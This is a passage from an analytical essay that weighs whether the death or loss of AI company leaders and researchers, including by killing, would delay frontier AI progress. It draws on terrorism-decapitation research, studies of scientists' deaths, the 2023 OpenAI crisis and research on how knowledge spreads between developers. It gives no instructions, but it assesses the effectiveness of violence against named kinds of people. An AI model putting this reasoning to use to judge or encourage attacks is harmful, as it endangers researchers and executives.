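His main contrast is with drug cartels, which are violent and secretive but exist to make money, and the profits attract new leaders even when the job is extremely dangerous. A leaked American government report from 2010 concluded that removing important cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. The cocaine industry did not collapse when Colombian and American forces killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993.

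The cartel example also shows the difference between an organisation's survival and the supply of its product. The studies of terrorism examine whether a particular group survived, while the research on drugs examines whether cocaine kept arriving. The second is closer to the question of whether AI development would continue, because other suppliers can meet the same demand even if one organisation is ruined.

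Price's statistics don't test his explanation directly, because he treats every group in his sample as violent, clandestine and based on values, and so has no groups without these features for comparison. Jordan makes a similar criticism and adds that Price never clearly defines a values-based organisation. Some terrorist groups pay their members, and some keep careful records.

Her own explanation begins with bureaucracy. Groups with rules, specialised departments and a clear chain of command can replace a leader more easily, as can groups with broad public support or a doctrine that does not depend on one person. For example, after an American air strike killed the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, the group set rules for choosing successors, so that legitimacy came from the position rather than the person holding it. Craig Whiteside describes this change in Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues'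 *Book Review Roundtable* (2021) and thinks it helped the organisation that became Islamic State survive the loss of later leaders.

### How far an AI company fits

Price and Jordan disagree about terrorist groups, but their explanations both imply that an organisation with established procedures and lawful authority, such as a company, would replace its leader fairly easily.

A frontier AI company does not use violence to do its work, and its chief executive's authority comes from company law and employment contracts. If the chief executive dies, the board can appoint a successor the same day with the power to sign contracts, approve budgets and give instructions. Employees do not need unusual personal devotion to keep coming to work.

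AI companies keep secrets from competitors, including unreleased models and research methods, but their managers can still write these down and share them with colleagues. The companies also have deputies, accounts and personnel records, which a group hiding from the police might avoid. Publicly traded companies usually have to tell investors about a change of chief executive, and the New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to adopt guidelines on succession, including in an emergency.

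Values are the hardest of the three features to judge. Several leading AI companies began with an explicit mission, and some employees joined because they believed in it. A founder may have recruited many of the senior staff and settled arguments about what the mission requires. In some technology companies, founders also hold special voting rights that weaken the board's control. Such a company partly resembles Price's values-based groups.

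It also has a great deal of money. Salaries and shares give employees a reason to stay after a leader has gone, and the pay and status of the top job attract candidates. Investors who have committed billions of dollars will press the board to fill the post quickly. The mission may not depend on the founder either, because the belief that advanced AI is possible and worth building is widespread in the industry. Jordan says that some religious doctrines similarly survive in a community without the leader who preached them.

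An AI company therefore has at most one of Price's three features, and only in part. By his account, it should survive losing its leader. But this argument is an analogy from armed groups, and research on companies provides a more direct test.

### Chief executives and heads of state

Price reviewed older research on companies and reported that leaders' measurable influence on performance was often weaker than expected, because boards, markets and regulations limit what leaders can do. Later studies found larger effects by looking at leaders' absences that were largely unrelated to company performance.

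*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used Danish hospital records and found that companies became less profitable when their chief executive was in hospital, but not similarly so when other senior managers were. The effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff, and AI developers fit both descriptions. However, most of the companies were small or medium-sized, and a hospital stay is temporary, unlike the permanent loss of a leader. Colleagues may postpone decisions until the chief executive returns, whereas a permanent successor would make them.

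Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, found that Norwegian start-ups performed much worse for years after their founder died. The founder of a very small business may be its main salesperson, technical expert and only manager, so this is weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees.

Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985), in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, found that a large company's share price tended to rise after the sudden death of an executive who had founded it. One explanation is that shareholders expected a successor to run the company more profitably, or a buyer to take it over. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they are only indirect evidence about the pace of a company's research.

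These studies contradict the idea that chief executives are interchangeable. A company can earn less after losing its leader, and its research might slow down too. But the studies only measure the harm to that company, so they don't show how much the loss delays the whole field.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth often changed after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but showed no clear change after a democratic leader died. The effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature constrained the ruler.

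In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken used the method Johnston later adopted, comparing assassinations of national leaders with failed attempts between 1875 and 2004. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Assassinating a democratic leader produced no comparable change in the system of government.

Assassinations have changed the course of some countries, and they mattered most where one person held power that no institution could check. In this respect, a chief executive who answers to a board, investors and regulators is closer to a democratic leader, while one who controls the board is closer to an autocrat. But neither kind of chief executive controls the other companies in the industry the way an autocrat controls a country.

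### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. The company's statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. By Monday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

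Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might accept unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a mostly new board.

OpenAI's board filled the position easily, appointing two replacements in three days, as Yudkowsky's premise about executives would predict. But most of the staff refused to accept its decision, which shows that the legal power to appoint a leader does not guarantee that employees will follow. This part of Price's theory fits OpenAI best.

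The letter does not show that Altman himself was hard to replace, because employees had other reasons to sign it. They were angry about how the board had acted and how little it had explained. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, which gave them a financial interest in a quick settlement. Nobody can tell how much loyalty, principle and money each contributed to the decision to sign.

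The crisis had little visible effect on OpenAI's products. On 21 November, while it was still unresolved, the company made ChatGPT's voice feature available to all free users. Its GPT Store, an online shop for customised versions of ChatGPT, was planned for November but opened on 10 January 2024, a delay of about six weeks that OpenAI attributed to unexpected events. The delay affected only one product and may have had other causes too, and it doesn't show that research was held up for as long.

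The effect on the frontier was probably even smaller. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 was much longer than the crisis, so the field would have lost only about five days even if all of OpenAI's research had stopped from Friday to Tuesday.

A mass move to Microsoft would have taken longer, perhaps weeks or months. Employees would have needed new contracts, access to computers and a new organisation, and some might have gone elsewhere. But Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so the team could have resumed much of its work there. This supports Yudkowsky's prediction that researchers would move if their company closed its AI programme.

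A killing could disrupt a company more or less than this dispute did. Altman wanted to return, and a powerful company was ready to employ his colleagues. After a death, employees could not demand that their leader come back or follow him to another company. They would be grieving and perhaps frightened, which could slow their work for longer than five days. But they would have no reason to blame the board, and might unite behind a successor.

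OpenAI lost several other senior leaders over the following year. Its chief scientist left in May 2024, and its chief technology officer and chief research officer announced their departures in September. In December it released the full version of o1, which went to the top of Epoch's index. OpenAI was therefore able to finish and release a leading model despite losing much of its senior technical leadership within a year. But these leaders had overseen much of the work on o1 before they left, so the model's success doesn't rule out that their departures harmed OpenAI.

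## What happens to research when scientists are lost

Any harm these departures did to OpenAI's research could take years to appear, because part of the loss would be ideas that nobody has had yet. Economists have looked for such losses in other sciences by following teams, departments and fields for years after scientists died early or governments forced them out.

Simply comparing teams with and without eminent scientists would exaggerate how much those scientists matter, because good researchers seek out good colleagues and well-funded laboratories. Economists therefore use natural experiments, as in the research on chief executives who went into hospital. An early death or a political purge has little to do with how the research was going, so similar teams that lost nobody show roughly what would have happened without the loss.

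### The deaths of eminent scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 161 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1982 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still doing research. They had an average of 51 co-authors each. After a scientist's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 10 per cent and stayed lower.

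Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas that nobody replaced. The drop in output was larger among co-authors who worked on subjects similar to the dead scientist's, and about twice as large among the scientist's former trainees. The most recent collaborators did not suffer most, as they should have if the co-authors had only lost help with unfinished projects. The drop was also no larger where the dead scientist had connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, as it should have been if the co-authors had lost a patron.

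This counts against redundancy within a team, but other people might still have taken up the scientist's subject. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined that possibility using the deaths of 452 scientists between 1975 and 2003. It divided their work into 3,076 narrow subfields, grouping papers by subject matter rather than by who cited whom. It then compared the change in each subfield with the change over the same years in similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

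Papers in the subfield by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent. This is a bigger drop than in the 2008 study, probably because it counts only papers on the dead scientist's subject, so a collaborator who moved to another subject adds to it. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers to begin with, so the combined effect is roughly

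0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5%

This agrees with the direct estimate of 5.2 per cent, which is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew over time, and five years after the death, the newcomers' gains fully offset the collaborators' losses.

After the scientist's death, newcomers published about 38 per cent more papers that later ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations, while their output of the least-cited papers did not clearly change. Most came from other fields and worked on the subfield's central questions, but they brought newer ideas and seldom built on the dead scientist's papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Fewer outsiders seem to have entered subfields where the scientist's collaborators were close-knit or sat on grant committees.

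These results partly support Yudkowsky's third premise, that if one researcher doesn't make a discovery, someone else will. The newcomers did not publish more in total but moved from other subjects, which presumably lost some of their attention. The count also leaves out the dead scientists' own papers, so it can't show that science as a whole lost nothing. And five years is much longer than the few months Yudkowsky suggests.

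Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings too widely. Where research needs scarce and expensive equipment, the people who already control it are more likely to take over than outsiders, and whether the pattern holds in industry is an open question. Frontier AI research is done in industry on very expensive equipment, so if a leading researcher died, colleagues and the staff of rival companies would probably be best placed to continue the work, because they already have the chips.

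The head of a Toronto laboratory writes in *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022* that others would have found the double helix of DNA within a year or two of Watson and Crick, and that the same is true of his own discoveries. This is only his opinion, though it plays down his own importance. Marder (2015), in *Lost voices*, stresses instead that when a scientist dies early, everyone else loses the science that person would have done. Both can be right, because DNA has the same structure whoever looks for it, but another scientist might never choose the same problems or approach them in the same way.

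### Dismissals in Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and in 1938 it did the same in Austria. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, traced the effect on physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. About 15 per cent of physicists, 14 per cent of chemists and 19 per cent of mathematicians lost their posts, including many leaders in their fields. The dismissed physicists' papers had received 64 per cent of all citations to German and Austrian physics papers published before 1933.

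The losses were very uneven, so researchers can separate their effect from everything else that happened to Germany in those years. Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians and none of its physicists. For every 10 per cent of its staff that a department lost, its output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely departments differ. Affected departments were still behind in 1980, nearly fifty years later. Allied bombing did less harm to research, and the bombed departments had recovered by 1961.

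This is partly because the departments became smaller, but the quality of later recruits also fell. Good scientists attract other good scientists, according to the 2016 version of *Bombs, brains, and science*, so a department that lost its best people then hired weaker ones. Waldinger estimates that affected departments published 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals up to 1980, a third less than they otherwise would have. By comparison, the dismissed scientists themselves had produced 1,181 papers.

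Taken alone, this is strong evidence against the futility argument, since it shows that an institution may not replace lost researchers for decades. But the study measures departments, so if a physicist left Göttingen and did the same work in New York, the figures would include Göttingen's loss but not New York's gain. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and most of those who left found posts at foreign universities.

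*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares US patents in the research fields of chemists who emigrated to the United States with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. This figure may be too low, because the émigrés may have ended up in less promising areas of American research. An estimate that allows for this, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, gives 71 per cent, or about 170 extra patents per class of invention each year. Most of the increase came from Americans who were new to these fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive. Patenting stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

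The dismissals therefore damaged German departments for half a century but helped American chemistry within a few years. Nobody can subtract one effect from the other, because one was measured in papers and the other in patents. The world may have lost research overall, since émigrés lost time and some of the newly recruited Americans would otherwise have invented something else. But the loss to physics or chemistry as a whole was much smaller than a German department's loss suggests. An AI company could likewise be weaker for years after losing its best researchers, while the field is delayed by only a few months.

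The dismissed scientists who brought their knowledge to the United States could do so because they were still alive. A few of the dismissed never left Germany, and most of those died in concentration camps or killed themselves. The émigré study is therefore a good guide to what happens when researchers resign or a company closes, but a poor one to what happens when someone kills them. The studies of early deaths are closer to that case, and in those studies the field recovered because other people moved in.

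### Ukrainian science since 2022

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly such losses appear, though the evidence is still provisional. In *War and Science in Ukraine* (2023), Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after the invasion, and that about 5 per cent of the most prolific were publishing with a foreign affiliation. War had damaged buildings at 22 per cent of the leading universities, but the loss of people explained more of the decline. The initial drop may have been smaller than measured, because databases had not yet listed every paper from 2022. The long-run drop is probably larger, as they point out, because papers often appear long after the research behind them.

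In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) followed Ukrainian scholars through their publications and found a much bigger change. The number who published from Ukraine fell by 13,000 between 2021 and 2023. Just over 1,600 left for good and published abroad in 2023. A scholar counts as active only in a year when they publish a paper, so the rest had not necessarily given up research. Some were probably fighting, caring for relatives or working without electricity.

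Scientists also changed what they studied. Those who left published more in particle physics, where large international projects could take them in, while those who stayed turned to economic recovery, education and farming. Both groups published less in areas that depend on particular equipment or patients, especially medicine. Moving a scientist to safety therefore preserves the work only if the new place has what the work requires. An AI researcher who changes employer needs compute, which large rival companies can provide but most universities can't.

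An invasion affects every institution in a country at once and lasts for years. The Ukrainian figures show what a state at war can do to research, but they can't be used to estimate what one attacker could do to an industry spread over several countries.

### How many people work on frontier AI, and how often they move

There is no agreed count of the people who work on frontier AI, but the contributor lists in developers' technical reports give a rough idea. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people, Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 names over 500, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model names about 200. The lists are not strictly comparable, since some include people who labelled data or handled business matters.

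Each loss hurts more on a team as small as DeepSeek's, because one person is a larger share of 200 than of 3,000. But if 200 people with enough chips can build a model close to the frontier, many organisations could assemble such a team, which would make any one team easier to replace. In the earlier model, with its power of 0.5, losing one average member of a team of 200 delays that team, not the whole field, by about a day a year. The team's delay would be about nine days if that member did the work of ten.

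AI companies also lose people routinely. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Between a tenth and a fifth of recruits therefore leave each year, which is more than the sudden loss of 5 per cent of researchers in the earlier example. However, people who leave in the ordinary way can hand over their work, and many join a competitor, so the field keeps their skills.

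A group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Anthropic became one of its closest rivals, so the field had two leading developers instead of one. In the German case, the émigrés' old departments declined, but OpenAI recruited successfully after the group left, perhaps because it was growing fast and had money.

The biggest wave of hiring came in the summer of 2025, when Meta offered very large pay packages to researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. OpenAI still released GPT-5 that August, although it had done most of the work before those people left. Meta's new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark*, 2026), less than a year after the hiring began. The model did not put Meta in the lead, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's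 index. Expensive recruits evidently can't recreate everything a leading developer has, at least not in a year.

Half of the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left by February 2026. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 in August and claimed that the model matched recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 9to5Mac (2026). If the claim is right, the company kept up with these competitors despite losing half its founders, though it might have done better had they stayed.

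These cases show that companies cope with departures and that skills spread to competitors. But everyone involved chose to leave, so the cases are weak evidence of how a team would respond to losing a colleague to violence.

### What changes when AI does more of the research

The studies of scientists' deaths describe research that people did almost entirely themselves. AI companies now say that their own systems do a growing share of the work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*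 (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of research, since programs can be long and routine. At OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, as Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

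The results of an outside test were less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that machines are replacing programming skill sooner than judgement about what a result means.

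Automation makes research less dependent on individuals if AI systems can stand in for the missing people. Suppose that AI does half of a laboratory's research and the laboratory loses 5 per cent of its staff. If the AI systems add to the staff's work without relying on it, total research effort falls by 2.5 per cent and, with the same power of 0.5, progress slows by about 1.3 per cent. If a person has to check every result, the amount of AI work the laboratory can use also falls by 5 per cent, and progress slows by about 2.5 per cent, as it would without AI.

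Relying on an employer's unreleased models may also make researchers less mobile, because they would have to leave those models behind on moving to a competitor, much as some Ukrainian scientists left their equipment. A company that kept its models and chips could replace people more easily, but the people who left would take less of their productivity with them. Over time, the futility argument would depend less on the number of researchers and more on how many developers have capable models and the chips to run them.

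### The argument that someone else would do the job

Some people who work at AI companies fear what the companies are building but say they stay because someone else would take their place. This is Yudkowsky's premise about replacement applied to a career. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that, to judge how much good or harm a job does, a person should consider what would have happened if another candidate had taken it.

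The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, had promoted this reasoning but later warned that it had overstated it. When one person leaves a profession, pay has to rise a little to attract a substitute, and at the higher pay employers want slightly fewer people. In a simple labour market, each departure reduces total employment by

d / (s + d)

where d measures how strongly employers' demand for staff responds to pay, and s how strongly the supply of candidates does. If the two are equal, each departure removes half a job. AI companies' willingness to pay enormous salaries suggests that d is low, which favours full replacement. But if few people have the skills, s is low too, and the fraction could still be large. Nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

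Even if every lost researcher were replaced, it would still matter who did the work. After the deaths of eminent life scientists, newcomers kept the subfields going but took them in different directions. Similarly, an employee who cares about safety might make different choices from a successor without slowing the company down. That is a better reason to stay than the claim that leaving would change nothing. The two reasons also conflict, because an employee whose replacement would do exactly the same work does not make the company safer.

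The fact that a researcher would be replaced may not settle the moral question either. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, someone keener will take the job. Williams thought that a person's own convictions matter in such a case, even if refusing makes the outcome slightly worse. For the same reason, an AI researcher can accept that resigning won't delay AI progress and still resign.

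Opponents of violence who argue that researchers are replaceable should also accept that one researcher who quits will barely slow the field. But someone who resigns can still speak publicly, advise a government or work on safety elsewhere, and colleagues may follow. The replacement argument also weakens when many people act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board could have replaced any one of the 700 employees who signed the letter threatening to resign, but not all of them.

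## How technical knowledge spreads between developers

The field can replace a lost researcher or company only if other people have the same knowledge or can acquire it. Yudkowsky's third premise is that someone will have it within a few months. Developers learn from one another through papers, published models, staff who change jobs, the outputs of rival products and news that something works. If a leading developer closed, only some of these channels would stay open, which would affect how quickly its rivals could progress without it.

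### Papers and published models

A paper describes a method explicitly, so any reader can start testing the method the day the paper comes out. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which was built on that design.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows how much a developer can take from other people's work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations in the model's pre-training, only five of which DeepSeek developed. The list relies on citations, and developers tend to cite their own colleagues, so the true share from outside DeepSeek may be higher.

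Developers can learn more from an open-weight model than from a paper, because they can study the working system, and its makers often publish a technical report as well. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues in *How useful is the information you get* that such models reveal much of what matters about training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The makers still withhold some details, such as the mix of training data, but Redwood doubts that this matters much.

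Developers can learn about a new method faster than they can put it to use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a developer who understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. Finding out which details matter takes longer. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still have to experiment even when they copy other developers' methods.

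### Staff who change employer

People who move to a rival bring tacit knowledge, such as which experiments failed and what a training run looks like when it is going wrong. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that companies gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from knowledgeable employers, an effect economists call "learning by hiring", and that restrictions on changing jobs make it harder for companies to absorb outside knowledge. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) adds that people typically acquire AI skills through experience in capable organisations, so a recruit may know practices that the new employer could not have read about.

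A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *How useful is the information you get* similarly says that people inside a company would learn less from access to all its documents than from running experiments there and seeing the results. If that is right, a rival gains more by hiring an experienced researcher than by reading everything the researcher has written.

Researchers who change employers spread knowledge slowly when their new team has to build everything else. Anthropic's founders took about two years to release their first Claude model to the public, in March 2023. Meta was quicker after hiring researchers in 2025, but it already had chips, data and engineers. A researcher who joins an established rival can pass on an idea much sooner, though a competing product may still take months.

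### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can send a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method loosely called distillation. This transfers much of what the rival's model can do without revealing how the rival trained it, and it can start as soon as the rival's model is on sale.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't need much data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax's alleged 10 million exchanges with Claude could have supplied 100 billion tokens. Fast Company Middle East reports similar attempts on Google's Gemini, including one user who allegedly prompted it more than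 100,000 times.

Distilled copies of R1 get worse as they get smaller. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer match broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Developers with less computing power still have to do some large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

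Distillation also depends on the leader staying in business. If the leader closed and withdrew its models, followers would keep the answers they had already collected but get no more. This is one reason rivals might slow down after losing the company ahead of them, as in the earlier formula L + rT. Followers could still use the outputs of open-weight models, but could learn from them only what those models can already do.

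### The news that something is possible

A company that announces a breakthrough also tells its rivals that the problem has a solution. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first person to run one, in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later.

A small academic team with limited computing power imitated AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, from little more than an outline. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's first results, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which used the same broad design. They did not have the detailed AlphaFold 2 paper, which came out on the same day as their own. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the computing power.

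OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to reason at length before it answered. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes its reasoning as roughly comparable to o1's, although DeepSeek reportedly had only 100 to 150 engineers. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, but its figure for o1 is a guess.

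Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within two weeks of the announcement. Even if that is true, Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its rivals were further behind than these dates suggest.

American officials had a similar debate over nuclear secrets in the late 1940s. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, wanted above all to protect the most advanced technical details. His opponents thought that knowing the general outline would save a follower more time than knowing those details, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The reasoning models are evidence for the opponents' view, since several companies followed within months without being given the method. RoseTTAFold is evidence for both views, because the outline helped its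 makers come close to the original system's accuracy but not match it.

### How much of a leader's advantage is secret

If leading developers are ahead mainly because of secret methods, losing one of them would remove knowledge that its rivals lack. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their statistical model divides each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts:

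score = computing power + progress shared by all developers + the developer's own advantage + whatever is peculiar to the model

(The calculation uses a transformed version of the score so that the parts can be added.)

The developer's own advantage accounts for 14 to 34 per cent of the differences between models, depending on the models compared. But it matters much less at the frontier, where computing power explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Shared progress over the period let developers reach the same score with 7.5 times less computing power. The computing power needed halved about every seven months, close to the eight months that RAND, an American research institute, gives for 2012 to 2023.

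These results suggest that a rival with as many chips as the leader could usually get close to the leader's performance without its secrets. But they probably exaggerate the growth in computing power at the frontier, because the best early model in the comparison is Meta's Llama 2, even though the stronger GPT-4 was already available. A company also needs skill to use a very large number of chips at once. If only the companies with the most chips have that skill, the effects of the skill will be counted as effects of the chips.

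Each developer's estimated advantage is also an average over the whole period, so a breakthrough that puts a company ahead for six months would mostly show up as a peculiarity of one model. Some of what looks like a company's secret may come from another company. Microsoft has the largest advantage in the study, using computing power 60 times as efficiently as small developers, but it trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models.

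SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* measured the spread of ideas by timing how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of each new "era". It found that this time has halved with each generation. This is compatible with the fairly steady lag of a few months that Epoch AI reports, because the leaders keep improving in the meantime.

### Discoveries that several people make

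The speed of copying is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's premise, because rivals copied o1 after OpenAI had announced that the method worked. If OpenAI had closed in August 2024, its rivals would have had to discover the method themselves. The premise therefore requires the stronger claim that people make the same discoveries independently.

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place (AcaWiki, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*). One of their examples, quoted in Kelly (2010), is the electric railway. At least six men claimed to have invented it, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether anything else could have happened once railways and electric motors existed.

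Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people would make each one, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Publishing a discovery stops other people from finishing the same work, so many multiples never appear in the record. The historian John Hedley Brooke mentions Merton's argument that scientists' anxiety about being first supports his proposal. Charles Darwin had good reason to worry, since Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently.

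Independent discoveries of the same thing show that it would have been found anyway, but not how soon. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes Merton's own example, Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries, but 46 years passed between Cavendish finding the relation now known as Ohm's law in 1781 and Georg Ohm publishing it in 1827. Few people studied electricity in that period.

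Merton (1963) was more careful about calling discoveries inevitable than people who cite him often are. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he notes that historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed. Nobody therefore knows how many competent people have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If the number working on it falls far enough, he warns, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable". He also thought that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, so a field might need a group of people to replace one.

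A simple calculation, which is not Merton's, shows why the number matters. Suppose that n equally good teams are working independently on a problem, that each is as likely to solve it in one month as in any other, and that the first solution will take T months on average. If one team stops, the expected delay is

delay = T / (n − 1)

If ten teams would take a year to make a discovery, losing one adds about six weeks. If two teams would take a year, losing one adds another year. If only one team is working on the problem, losing it delays the discovery until somebody else takes up the problem. These estimates are rough because real teams share ideas and differ in ability.

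Reasoning models were probably a discovery that many teams were close to. DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It is much harder to tell how close anyone else was to the transformer in 2017, because once Google had published it, other researchers no longer needed to invent it. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most notable innovations, including the modern transformer-based language model, the laws that relate performance to scale, and reasoning models. That could mean few organisations are capable of such work, or only that the organisations with the most chips tend to make such discoveries first.

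The premise is therefore plausible for the next step in a line of research that several companies are pursuing. It is much less certain for an idea that most researchers would consider unpromising, since very few teams may be working on it. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas these are, and an unusual idea may not be necessary.

### Whether a technology can be uninvented

The best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. Documents would survive, but anyone rebuilding the weapons would have to reinvent part of the technology.

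MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store it and send it to strangers, whereas tacit knowledge may be impossible to write down. In the 1940s, many physicists underestimated how much tacit knowledge a bomb would require. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

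An American experiment in the 1960s suggests otherwise. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. They produced a credible design but did not build it, so the experiment did not test whether they had the practical skills to do so.

Tacit knowledge can also fade while an institution survives. Gusterson (2005) describes American weapons scientists trying to train successors on devices that they could no longer test. Even a change of glue could make design teams fear that an ageing weapon would no longer work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of such knowledge as one part of lasting disarmament, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

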